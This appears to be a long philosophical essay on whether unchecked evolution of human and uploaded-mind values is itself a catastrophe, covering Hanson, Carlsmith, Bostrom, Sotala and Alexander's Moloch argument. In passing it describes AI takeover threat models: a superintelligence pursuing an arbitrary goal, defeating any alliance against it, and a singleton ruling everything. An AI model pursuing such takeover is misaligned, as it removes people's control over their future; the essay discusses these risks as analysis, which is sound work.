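# Unchecked Evolution of Human Values as a Catastrophe in Its Own Right

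## The objection from human value change, and the reply that accepts it

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that human values, if left to change unchecked, could end up somewhere disastrous. They worry that people, or software copies of people, will compete for so long that the winners no longer have experiences, free time or concern for anyone else. This could happen without a hostile machine. In this discussion, value drift means change in a population's values that does not result from reflection its earlier members would endorse. Selection means change in a population because some types of agent gain numbers or resources faster than others.

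Much of the debate starts from the fragility claim made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI. He holds that a future that did not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth, because human value has many parts and losing a single one can ruin the whole. For example, a mind with every human value except boredom might replay one optimal experience until the end of time.

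Yudkowsky mainly worries about machines, because developers might get a machine's goals slightly wrong and the machine might then remake the world to suit those goals. But the claim also applies to human descendants, who might fail to inherit human values in enough detail.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson pressed this point in April 2023. His argument has three premises:

1. Humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
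2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
3. That pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three hold, our descendants will soon have values, beliefs and habits very different from ours. Even if nobody ever builds an advanced AI, they will be "unaligned", as AI researchers call a system whose goals differ from those its makers wanted. The general form of this argument, the parity objection, is that arguments for fearing AI values apply equally to the values of future humans.

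*Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases three recorded conversations in which Hanson tried the argument out on people who fear AI more than he does. In one, Hanson says that the economy now doubles about every 15 years, that a few hundred years ago doubling took 1,000 years, and that 20,000 years ago it took 250,000. A fiftyfold rise from today's rate would mean a doubling every three or four months. If values changed correspondingly faster, people alive now could live alongside stranger and more powerful descendants, and come into conflict with them.

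The argument depends heavily on that "if", and a rough historical match between economic and cultural change does not show that fifty times the growth brings fifty times the change in values. It is also hard to picture growth on that scale without AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar point to Hanson, saying he struggled to imagine technology advancing indefinitely but never towards AI. "The human future without AI", which Hanson wants to compare with the AI future, is therefore poorly defined.

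Hanson compares the default human future with the scenario in which one AI suddenly improves itself, takes over the world and kills everyone, and he counts only a few differences. The AI's makers build it from metal and mathematics instead of raising it as a child, the change comes faster, and a single dominant AI is less likely than a whole world of agents to respect the property of obsolete humans. The last difference is a real concession, because under gradual change older minds might at least retire on their investments, though Hanson does not think anyone can count on that.

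Hanson addresses the underlying fear in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He allows that people have gained from change so far but may have been lucky, and that indefinite change might carry civilization somewhere they would hate. One could respond by halting change, or by creating a central power strong enough to permit only the changes most people approve. Hanson grants that these responses may be worth considering and adds that AI is not the fundamental problem.

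Two years later Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replied that this reasoning proves "way too much". He argued that natural selection and cultural training shape human descendants too, so by the same logic those descendants will feel no joy and will kill anyone weaker than themselves. Some people objected that AI changes faster. He answered that cultural change should also be fast, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than how much the creatures involved experience. Others objected that human desires are harder to change than an AI's, and he replied that culture makes humans quite pliable.

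### The possible replies

Someone who fears AI can respond to this objection by denying that human values drift so far, by no longer fearing AI, or by accepting that human value drift is bad too.

Some people deny that human values will drift beyond what we can appreciate. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested to Hanson that people's means change a great deal while a core of ends, such as experiencing happiness, has changed little. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilization that had the values of China in 2000 BC. Both suspect that biology keeps human values within bounds. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson replies that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us, and that the denial requires AI values to leave the range we can appreciate but human values to stay inside it, whatever happens to human technology and culture. The appeal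 to biology also works only as long as people keep roughly the brains they have now.

In 2023, Hanson was not worried about human values changing. He told Grace that he would prefer a future of expansion into space, even with weird descendants, to one in which worldwide control keeps humanity in the solar system to decay. When Mowshowitz pressed him, though, he admitted that a future of vast uniformity, with no complexity anywhere, would be "pretty disappointing". He has since come to fear cultural drift for a quite different reason, which is that he thinks too little selection now acts on cultures.

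Accepting that both are bad means treating unchecked human evolution as a catastrophe in its own right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached this view nineteen years earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), so Hanson's critics did not invent it as a concession under pressure. Bostrom described futures in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent forms of organization but gradually eliminates every form of being that we care about. He argued that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy to control human evolution could prevent this.

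A co-author of the 2025 book made a similar argument in the comments beneath *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, saying that good things last because beings who love fun deliberately make other beings who love fun. By analogy, an engine may still run after informed changes to its design, but random changes will wreck it. Hanson asked in return whether informed change is any more feasible for human descendants than for AI ones. It is a good question, and it shows that both sides are now asking who or what steers the change.

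In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) draws the conclusion most directly. Suppose Hanson is right that the values of future humans would, by default, drift until those humans were like "paperclippers" to us, meaning hypothetical AIs that care only about making paperclips and turn everything into them. The world they made would then be worthless from our point of view. Carlsmith says that anyone who wants the future to be good would then need more control over where values go, in people as well as in AI. Hanson offered this similarity between people and AI as a reason to worry less about AI, but Carlsmith points out that it can equally be a reason to worry about people.

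Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overstates how far humans have drifted and would drift, and he finds Hanson's case that AIs will turn out similar to us under-argued. He also distinguishes the fear that the long-run future will be empty of value from the fear that AI will kill the people now living. The parity objection conflates the two, but human drift bears only on the first. A person could accept everything Hanson says about descendants without fearing the second any less.

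More control sounds sinister, and Carlsmith admits that it makes him uneasy. But he argues that steering values does not have to mean brainwashing anyone or fixing today's opinions for ever. Most of us want to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse if we thought it through. To show how steering can differ from brainwashing, he imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, a paperclipper. Someone diverts it towards a different button, which will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. This does not tamper with Sally's mind, because she never existed. The example is simpler than real life, where parents, schools and governments shape people who already exist, but it does show that influencing which values come into the world differs from overwriting the values of someone already in it.

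### What the ancient Greeks would have to regret

Hanson has an appealing objection to all such steering of values. The ancient Greeks would have disliked much about us, and surely we are glad that they did not manage to make us more like them. Why, then, should we try to make our descendants more like us?

Carlsmith thinks we should not judge a change in values by asking the people it produces. Almost anyone will be glad that the process that created them did not produce someone with different values instead. If we carelessly bring about a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible, they too will be grateful that we did not interfere, so their gratitude is no evidence that we did well.

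His replacement test is whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection and with full understanding, would be glad that they had not made our values more Greek. Aristotle, for example, held that some people are slaves by nature. If we could explain to him why this is false, and he came to agree, then preventing the abolition of slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. In that case, a Greek who left the future alone would have chosen well, regardless of whether we are pleased with the choice.

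Hanson cannot easily take comfort from this, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. In the conversation with Mowshowitz, he calls argument a relatively weak cause and says that the world changes and people go along with it. He also thinks ancient people would object that, among other things, we have dropped their gods, talk back to authority, and put romance above devotion to family. Carlsmith points out that if the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and we should copy their hands-off policy, then we are adopting a policy that we should expect to horrify us, even on reflection.

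Nobody can run the test, so every answer is a guess. Mowshowitz's is that the average ancient Greek would get over the shock and endorse most of what we believe, including the end of slavery, and that people who had worshipped Apollo for practical benefits would stop minding the loss of that worship once the benefits had gone. Aaronson cited Rebecca Goldstein's novel *Plato at the Googleplex*, in which Plato arrives in the present and adopts modern attitudes almost at once. Aaronson found that implausible but thought a decade might be enough. Hanson replied that many people would attribute such a convergence to Plato being human like us. The answer probably varies from value to value. A Greek might come to accept the end of slavery, for example, but never accept the way we treat our elders.

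Even if the ancient Greeks would approve of today's values on reflection, we could infer little from that about the future. Values can change for reasons unrelated to reflection and still happen to become ones that people would approve of on reflection. Whether we should expect that luck to continue depends on what has caused the changes.

### Three causes of value change

Reflection is the benign cause of value change. Someone thinks hard about how farms treat animals, decides that it conflicts with what she already believes about cruelty, and stops eating meat. Her earlier self, given the same information and time to consider it, would plausibly agree. The definition of value drift excludes this kind of change.

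Random drift has no direction. Parents copy the first names they happen to hear, with small variations, and within three generations a school register looks completely different, although no name was better than another. Values can drift in the same way. In the conversation with Aaronson, Hanson reports that many of the people he has talked to imagine values taking a random walk through a space with very many dimensions. On this view, people like only a small part of the space, and a long enough walk takes values out of it. Aaronson objects that "a random point in the space of values" means little until somebody specifies how likely the various points are. This is a fair objection, because without those probabilities, the claim that random drift ends badly rests mostly on a mental picture.

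Selection does have a direction. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and regards many children as a blessing. Many members leave, but the sect has kept growing because the average Hutterite woman had nine children, according to 1985 research that he cites. Nine children per woman multiplies a population by about four and a half each generation. If half of every generation left, the rest would still more than double, and after ten generations there would be over 3,000 times as many of them. The real sect will not keep growing at this rate, partly because birth rates change, but a value can become common in this way without persuading any outsiders, because the people who hold it and pass it on leave more descendants.

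Births are only one way that values spread. Hanson told Grace that successful cultures spread by persisting, growing and being copied, and he takes this to be the main force behind past changes in values. In each case, the values that spread are those that help their holders to last or multiply. Selection favours these values whether or not we admire them, which is why the case for catastrophe relies much more on selection than on random drift.

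### Uploads and the Malthusian condition

All this happens slowly among ordinary humans. Bostrom remarks that if present social and economic conditions were somehow frozen, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated". Thomas Malthus, an English economist, argued that population tends to grow until it presses on the food supply. In a Malthusian condition, population has grown until average income is near subsistence. Rich countries have escaped this for now because their economies have grown much faster than their populations.

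Uploads, which are working software copies of human brains (also called emulations or "ems"), could end that escape quickly. Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes a society of uploads, expects that people will eventually be able to copy, speed up and improve them easily. A human worker takes some twenty years to raise and train, while a second copy of a trained upload would need only the hardware to run on.

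If an upload earns more than its hardware and electricity cost, someone can profit by making more copies until the extra labour pushes the wage down to roughly the cost of running one more. In Quillette, Hanson applies this reasoning to AIs, whose wages he expects to stay near subsistence because their numbers can grow so easily. The same reasoning applies to any worker an employer can copy.

Hanson finds uploads reassuring because he regards them as far more human than other AI. He also thinks they may long remain cheaper for many important tasks, which would undercut many fears about AI. Anyone who accepts that human drift is also dangerous would find the same facts worrying. A population of uploads would begin with human values copied in full detail, so at first the fragility claim would give no cause for alarm. But it would also reproduce faster than any human population ever has, on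 near-subsistence incomes.

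## How evolution could remove what people value: Bostrom's argument

Bostrom wrote *The Future of Human Evolution* to weaken the belief that evolution can be trusted to make things better, a belief someone could also apply to such a population of uploads. He calls it the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. People who hold it rely on the record so far. Life began without minds and went on to produce creatures with consciousness, language and reason, and over the past few centuries new technology and better institutions have made human lives much longer and richer. They infer that further evolution, whether of genes, ideas or machines, will also go well.

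Bostrom doubts that life's past successes show that its prospects are good. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it starts, before any creature there can wonder about its origins. Every creature that does wonder will then live on one of the remaining planets and will see a long run of past successes. It would see the same thing if life nearly always succeeded, so the run of successes is no evidence of good prospects. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, because only some of the possible histories leave anyone alive to observe them.

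The reply works better for the distant past than for recent times. People able to wonder about their origins existed long before factories and vaccines, so the need for an observer cannot explain why the last three centuries went well. Bostrom's separate explanation for those centuries is that recent prosperity depends on conditions that technology may remove.

Bostrom's main objection to the Panglossian view is that even a reliable trend can end. He sets aside sudden disasters and supposes that evolution keeps producing more complex and intelligent things. Two years earlier, in *Existential Risks*, he had called a gradual ending of this kind a "whimper", as opposed to a "bang" such as an engineered plague. He thought such an ending had a significant probability and set out his reasoning in eleven steps, which he described as a suggestive narrative, not a rigorous proof.

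Bostrom is just as guarded in the 2004 paper, writing that it "will not claim that this is what will happen". He claims that the bad outcomes may be the default, because we have no strong reason to think that future conditions will or won't favour them.

### The mindless outsourcers

In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, some people upload their minds and make many copies. Meanwhile, researchers learn to isolate a mind's modules, the parts that do particular jobs such as arithmetic or language, and to connect them to modules from other minds. Modules become standardized because those that follow a common standard can work with more partners and therefore earn more.

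An upload can now buy abilities instead of maintaining them. It might give up its own ability to do arithmetic and rent a specialist module when it needs to do its accounts, then later hire another to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it might let an executive module scan its goals, manage its assets and make the decisions about its life. Each purchase makes sense for the upload making it. Other uploads may prefer to keep their faculties, much as some people like to grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted.

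This could end in an economy of modules and vast colonies of modules, with nothing in it that resembles a person. Bostrom argues that such things might have no moral importance, however intricate they are. A multinational company is more complex than any of its employees, but most people assume that it is not conscious, and nobody mourns for its sake when it closes. A surgeon who removes a diseased module from a brain does not wrong the module. If everything in the new economy is like this, it could be immensely rich and technologically advanced without anyone in it to benefit. Bostrom writes that this would be, in a sense, an "uninhabited society". He thinks a mind on silicon can matter as much as one made of neurons, but he worries that these machines would not be conscious.

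Bostrom does not show that outsourcing mental work would lead to the loss of consciousness. When someone hires an accountant, the arithmetic still happens in a conscious mind, and a language module cut from a human upload might feel something too. Bostrom says that we can imagine a society in which no part is conscious, and that efficiency does not guarantee that we would avoid one.

Bostrom also considers the possibility that outsourcing stops early. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might need a matching executive module, in which case the most efficient bundle would be about the size of a human mind. Economists have long studied the similar question of why companies make some things themselves and buy others, and Bostrom cites Ronald Coase's 1937 article on the subject as background. Companies still do many tasks themselves, which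 suggests that outsourcing has limits. But those limits depend on how hard it is to communicate and to fit the parts together. Human brains cannot swap parts or exchange thoughts directly, so minds like ours may be the best design only under that restriction, which software minds would not have.

Bostrom kept this scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's guide to one part of the book, he adds that minds that outsource much of their thinking would become less distinct from one another, and that consciousness would survive only if it helped them earn their wages.

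### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, minds remain conscious, but their experiences contain very little of what makes life worth living. Bostrom lists things that people enjoy for their own sake, including humour, love, games, art, friendship, parenting and scientific discovery. People like these things because a taste for them once helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce. That taste may not help in an economy of uploads, where the workers who multiply fastest might be those who do nothing except dull, repetitive work aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

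The workers might not mind. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, predicted that cheap copying would make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again, and that most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short. It is less clear whether they would enjoy working all the time. The reading guide to *Superintelligence* gives reasons for hope, such as the absence of injuries and selection for people who like their work, but notes that happiness might not make anyone work harder.

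The guide quotes Hanson's advice to people who dislike the sound of this future. He compares them to parents thinking of disowning a child, who should first study the child's life carefully. In the same way, he says, critics should find out what the typical upload enjoys and takes pride in, and listen to its criticisms of our own time. Carlsmith's warning about beings who are grateful for whatever process made them applies here, because the workers' contentment would not show that nothing valuable had been lost. Still, Hanson is right that the details matter, since the scenario is bleak only if the profitable work is drab. Scientific discovery is on Bostrom's own list of worthwhile activities, and an upload that spent every hour on absorbing research would not obviously have a bad life.

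In both scenarios, the agents that Bostrom calls eudaemonic would lose out. These agents stay conscious and spend some of their resources on activities worth doing for their own sake.

### Why present comfort may not last

Human life today has plenty of consciousness and a fair amount of fun, but Bostrom argues that evolution could still remove them because humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their inherited desires do not lead them to have as many descendants as they could under present conditions. A man who wanted above all to maximize his offspring would donate as much sperm as clinics would take, and a woman with the same aim would donate eggs, but hardly anyone lives this way. Evolution gave our ancestors a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which was enough to produce descendants before contraception existed, but couples in rich countries now often have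 far fewer children than they could support.

If conditions stayed the same for long enough, this mismatch would shrink. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of birth control. Bostrom adds in *The Future of Humanity* that they might lose interest in spending many years in education. Culture could cause the same changes sooner, as the growth of the Hutterites suggests.

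Biology also slows population growth. A couple can produce about one child a year, and a child takes about a decade and a half to reach sexual maturity. As a result, the world population had been growing more slowly than the economy, by just over 1% a year compared with about 3%, according to Bostrom's figures from 2009. At those rates, average income rises by roughly 2% a year and doubles about every 35 years.

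Copying would remove both of these restraints. Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days or less, since a copied upload needs no raising or training. Human desires wouldn't have to evolve first either, because a single upload that wanted as many copies of itself as possible would pass that desire on to every copy.

No economy could keep pace with freely copying uploads for long. Bostrom points out that even if people colonized space in every direction at the speed of light, the resources they gained each year would grow only with the square of the time elapsed, because they would be adding a thin shell to an expanding sphere. Between the tenth year and the twentieth, the sphere's volume would grow eightfold, while even a population that doubled only once a year would grow 1,024-fold. A government that promised every upload a minimum income and let them copy freely would therefore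 quickly go bankrupt, and the Malthusian condition would return.

Bostrom thinks Malthus's prediction failed because of these two restraints. If he is right, two centuries of rising incomes are little evidence of what would happen in a world of uploads. By the same reasoning, his argument is much weaker for a world without minds that can be copied, such as uploads. In 2002, Bostrom dismissed the fear that people would slowly evolve to be less intelligent, because human genetic evolution is so slow that other developments would overtake it. If humans remain biological, much the same objection applies to a gradual loss of leisure, at least one caused by genetic evolution.

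### The hope that play survives as a signal

People dance, tell jokes and write poetry, and the mismatch between our desires and our surroundings does not explain why, since our Stone Age ancestors did many such things too. Other animals also put on extravagant displays. One common explanation is that a display works as a signal because it is hard for an unfit animal to produce. Only a fit peacock can grow and carry an enormous tail, so peahens that prefer large tails end up with fit mates. Human art and wit may show intelligence or health in a similar way. If future minds also needed to prove their qualities to each other, play and even consciousness might survive because they helped them do so.

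Bostrom admits that this is hard to rule out, but he gives three reasons to doubt it:

1. Many natural displays exist to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce by copying, with no mate to impress.
2. Advanced minds may have cheaper ways to prove what they are like. Professional lenders already care more about bank statements than about a customer's expensive watch. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make lying just as difficult, and an honest upload would not need to write a sonnet to show how clever it was.
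3. The displays that survive might be worthless in themselves. The Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest held ceremonies at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth, and some young men prove their courage through gang violence. Future signals might resemble the nightingale's song, but they might also resemble the croak of a toad.

The argument about auditors assumes that they could inspect the right things and that others would trust them. If either assumption failed, displays that use up a lot of resources would still be somewhat useful as signals. They could still be worthless in themselves, because a signal only has to be resource-intensive and hard to fake, and it does not have to be enjoyable.

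### A worked example

A small advantage can transform a population. Suppose type A reinvests everything it produces and grows by 10% a week, while type B spends a tenth of its output on living well and grows by 9% a week, starting with one A for every million Bs. Nobody has to design type A. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would upload their minds if they could, make many copies of themselves and happily give up their leisure to get ahead.

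If both types grow continuously at these rates, the ratio of As to Bs rises by about 1% a week. It has to rise a millionfold before the two types are level, which takes ln(1,000,000) / 0.01 weeks, or about 1,380 weeks. That is roughly 27 years, short enough to fit within a single career. If the growth rates were per year instead of per week, it would take about 1,380 years.

The change would be hard to notice for most of those 27 years, because Type A would remain below 1% of the population for nearly 18 of them. It would then take about another 18 years to go from 1% to 99%.

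How rare the As are at first makes little difference. Starting with one in a billion would only extend the wait to about 40 years. The share of output that the Bs spend on living well matters much more. If they spent a hundredth of it and grew by 9.9% a week, the As would need about 265 years to catch up. The example also assumes that living well only slows growth. If rest and pleasure made the Bs better workers, the gap in growth could disappear or even favour them.

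Type B could also disappear sooner than calculated. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom observes that uploads could foresee some of their own evolution and modify themselves without waiting for rivals to overtake them. A member of type B that understood the calculation might decide to become type A.

The growth rates could not last. At 9% a week, the Bs alone would multiply more than a hundredfold each year and more than ten billion times over in five years. The population would run out of new resources long before the two types drew level. After that, the As could grow only at the expense of the Bs.

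### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. They might lose their resources to more efficient rivals until they died out, as usually happens when one organism displaces another. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the world's population and wealth shrank towards zero.

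Much depends on whether they can keep their property. Hanson, quoted in *Racing Toward the Spike*, thought that uploads who limited their copying might escape the general poverty and turn small savings into great wealth for a few descendants. The reading guide to *Superintelligence* argues similarly that biological humans could do well from their investments, as long as nobody took too much of their property and their population did not grow too fast.

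Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could hold off stronger competitors forever. In 2002 he remarked that property rights would be hard to enforce over cosmic distances. But he thinks eudaemonic agents might survive even a war over resources. Unlike plants competing for the same patch of ground, intelligent agents can negotiate and form alliances, and some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way into the winning alliance.

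In his 2004 paper, Bostrom calls the outcome a disaster even if eudaemonic agents survive. He compares their competitors to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. Strict property rights would protect only what somebody already owned. Unclaimed regions of space would go to whoever arrived first, and the more efficient colonizers would eventually take all of them.

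He had been less sure about this two years earlier, when he wrote that a shrinking share "may or may not" count as a whimper, depending on how much potential was lost. The earlier wording seems more accurate, because a falling share is not always a loss. Bostrom says that robots without feelings could, in theory, benefit eudaemonic agents by increasing total resources, even while reducing the eudaemonic share. A tenth of a vast economy may support more good lives than the whole of a small one. Whether a falling share is a loss depends on what eudaemonic agents would have had without the competition.

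People will also disagree about how bad that loss would be. Someone who mainly wants existing people and their families to live well could be satisfied with one flourishing solar system in a galaxy of mindless machinery. Someone who thinks twice as many good lives are twice as good would consider that galaxy almost entirely wasted. The second person would accept Bostrom's verdict much more readily than the first.

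Bostrom makes a stronger case against the idea that the winners would deserve their victory because they were fitter. If a plague killed every mammal on Earth, the germ would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would think this made the result good.

### Spiegelman's monster

In 2012, Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI risk, made this argument more general and gloomier in *Technology will destroy human nature*. He argues that people have stayed recognizably human because of various constraints. People cannot merge their minds, edit their desires, copy the best workers or hand all their thinking to outside programs. As technology loosens these constraints, he predicts, some people will discard whatever has become unnecessary, and sooner or later they will outcompete everyone else.

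Two of the dangers on Sotala's list are Bostrom's scenarios. He also fears that people who could edit their desires would make themselves permanently blissful and do almost nothing else. That temptation is real, but this danger differs from Bostrom's scenarios because selection would work against it. Hard workers would outcompete the blissful idlers, who might ruin their own lives without becoming dominant.

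Bostrom's central image is a molecule known as Spiegelman's monster. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put the genetic material (RNA) of a virus that infects bacteria in a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they did this repeatedly. They cut the time between transfers in stages to five minutes, to favor the molecules that were copied fastest.

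The RNA could no longer produce working viruses after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length, and new molecules were appearing 15 times as fast as at the start. A virus in the wild needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the copying enzyme. In the test tube, the coat was useless and the experimenters supplied the enzyme, so those genes only slowed copying.

Sotala says that the RNA shrank from 4,500 bases, the chemical units of its code, to 220. The 1967 result was less extreme, a reduction from about 4,200 bases to about 700, according to the Linda Hall Library, a science library. The correction does not affect his point that replicators can quickly lose abilities they once depended on.

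The comparison is weaker in other respects. The RNA molecules had free supplies and only had to multiply, while uploads would have to support themselves through paid work. Bostrom also assumes that complexity keeps increasing, whereas the RNA became simpler. Sotala nevertheless goes further than Bostrom. He expects humanity to vanish eventually, possibly within his own lifetime, and doubts that any remedy will prevent it, including Bostrom's proposal of worldwide control over evolution.

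Spiegelman drew a more hopeful lesson from these experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969*, he could produce molecules with very different properties by changing the temperature, the nutrients or the time allowed for copying. Some even resisted chemicals that normally block RNA synthesis. He concluded that selection could have made the earliest genetic molecules longer and more complex if they faced problems that shorter molecules could not solve. Selection in the test tube stripped the virus down because it rewarded only copying speed. An economy of uploads would reward many other abilities, though it may not reward being conscious or enjoying life.

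## How competition makes everyone give up what they value: the Moloch argument

Bostrom's scenarios depend on software minds, but the American blogger Scott Alexander, in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), found the same kind of pressure in ordinary life. To keep up in the competition for money, votes or safety, people give up things they would much rather keep. Alexander argued that technology will strengthen this pressure until it destroys everything people care about.

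Alexander took the name from *Howl*, in which the poet Allen Ginsberg blames the ugliness of modern life on Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice. He talks about the process as if it were a person because that makes it easier to notice that no one is running it. Arms races, for example, continue even when every country involved would prefer to spend the money on something else.

### Fish farms and rats

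Alexander's examples share a pattern he calls a multipolar trap. Agents compete for something, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else they all value. The others must make the same sacrifice or fall behind. Once they all have, nobody is ahead any more, and everyone has lost something they valued.

He had worked out one case in an earlier essay criticizing libertarianism. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. If they all pollute, each loses $1,000 and earns nothing. A filter costs $300 a month and stops one farm's pollution, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700.

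Then one owner switches his filter off. He saves $300, loses only $1 to his own waste, and earns $999 while his neighbours earn $699. Whatever the other owners do, an owner earns $299 more by switching off his filter, so others follow. Once more than 300 filters are off, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone had a filter. But each remaining owner still gains by switching his off, so the rest do the same until they all earn nothing.

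In another example, a few rats reach an island full of food, where they live at ease and make art. Their numbers grow to ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and then some of each generation starve. One group gives up art to spend more time looking for food, so slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any group that revives it soon dies out. Rats that limit their families or save food for later do no better, because their less careful neighbours outnumber them and eat what they leave.

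### When a trap becomes selection

The fish farmers are in a trap. They still want a clean lake, but competition keeps them from acting on that value. A trap alone is not value drift, since nobody's values have changed. The rats, however, have gone through selection, because rats that cared about art have been replaced by rats that do not. If the competition stopped, the farmers would go back to using filters, but the rats might have no wish to go back to art.

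Alexander does not distinguish between these two processes. Later in the essay, he imagines a storm carrying some of the rats that had abandoned art to an empty island, where they have room to create masterpieces again. They could do that only if the desire to make art had survived.

A trap can turn into selection if it lasts. Suppose some fish farmers have promised to keep their filters on, and do so even at a loss. Once 700 other farms have switched theirs off, the promise-keepers earn nothing, while the polluters still make $300 a month. After a few more farms switch off, the promise-keepers start losing money and eventually have to sell, probably to farmers who broke the agreement. The new owners would still like the extra profit from a clean lake, but the next pact will be harder to make because the people who could be trusted to keep it have gone.

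Uploads could go much faster from having no time for something they value to no longer valuing it. Alexander imagines them editing their own minds, so an upload that loved music but never had time for it could delete the love instead of putting up with the frustration. Copies made after the edit would never have wanted music.

### What has limited the damage so far

Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not already made people give up things like music and weekends, and he thinks technology threatens all of them.

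One is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have plenty to eat, until their descendants use it up. Alexander thinks humanity is enjoying a similar windfall. There is currently enough to go round, so people can spend time on philosophy without losing their livelihood to someone who doesn't. He borrows Hanson's name for this period, the "dream time".

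The windfall has lasted partly because of physical limits, such as the slow pace of human reproduction, and partly because children leave the groups that raised them. Alexander discusses Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favours very large families. Its supporters calculated that if they started as 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would make up half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is correct, but they also admit that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, each couple's eight children would include only 1.6 lasting believers, and the movement would shrink.

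As in Bostrom's argument, copying uploads would remove both restraints, and the growing population would soon use up the spare resources.

Competitors also have to please people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia must grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept. Alexander thinks this protection is fragile. The owners might discover a pesticide that raises the yield but makes customers ill without their knowing why, or buy a robot that picks coffee more cheaply than any worker. Politicians have to please voters, but better propaganda might let them win votes without governing well.

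The last restraint is coordination, which usually means a rule and some way to enforce it. Governments can fine polluters, and students can shun classmates who cheat. Alexander grants that the internet makes organizing easier, but he worries about markets that no government can trace or stop. He also expects that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could defeat any alliance against it.

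Alexander shows how technology could weaken each restraint, but he doesn't show that it will weaken them overall. Technology can also strengthen them. For example, cheap chemical tests make a poisonous pesticide easier to detect. His case is most convincing for the limit on reproduction.

### A runaway AI and an upload economy

Alexander thinks that, without an extraordinary effort, the future will go one of two ways. In the future Yudkowsky fears, someone builds a superintelligence that uses everything to pursue an arbitrary goal. In the other, uploaded minds copy and edit themselves in an economy like the one Hanson describes. Competition removes their art, science and love, and perhaps finally their consciousness, which Alexander also discusses in *Growing Children for Bostrom's Disneyland*. Hanson does not consider the upload economy a nightmare, but Alexander thinks he is wrong.

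The runaway AI has no rivals left, so only the upload economy is a multipolar trap in the strict sense. Alexander still treats them as one failure, because in both cases something very powerful pursues a narrow goal and leaves no resources for anything else. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the essay in *Moloch Hasn't Won* explains that a process that pushes hard for one thing and gives no weight to another will by default work against the other whenever both need the same resources. An AI that wants paperclips could make them from the metal in a piano. An upload that wants more copies of itself, even though it was once human, could use the hours it would take to play the piano to make those copies.

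Alexander doubts that a community could protect itself by opting out. It might ban dangerous technology and support its artists, but if its neighbours did neither, it would have to imitate them, lose to them or spend more and more on keeping them out. He also doesn't expect the winners to leave a small reserve for everyone else, and compares them to rats, which don't set aside part of an island for artists. The comparison is weak here because rats can't negotiate agreements, and Bostrom thought that some agents who enjoy life might survive by bargaining.

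Alexander concludes that only a power above the competition could end it, and that this power would need to hold human values. He hopes for a friendly superintelligence, a singleton in Bostrom's terms, that would tend the whole universe like a gardener. He admits that putting one authority in charge of everything also risks another Stalin.

### The critics

In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, the Nintil blogger Artir argues that many traps disappear if people are 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. Alexander had imagined a country in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must join in killing anyone who refuses or complains. They all hate the rule, but nobody dares to be the first to break it. Artir replies that these people presumably have families, so someone could complain over dinner without being killed by their relatives, and the agreement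 to stop could then spread from friend to friend. This might work, but only if nobody informs, and real dictatorships have persuaded people to inform on their families.

Artir also proposes that the fish farmers sign a contract that takes effect only if all thousand of them sign, with a court to fine anyone who later switches off a filter. An owner who refuses earns nothing, while signing brings in $700 a month, and the fines remove the temptation to cheat.

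One owner might refuse to sign unless each of the others pays him P dollars. He would then earn 700 + 999P dollars a month, and they would earn 700 − P each. Artir points out that the total is still $700,000 a month, so the payment affects only how they divide the gains. But the contract needs a thousand signatures, and if every owner made the same demand, it might not get any.

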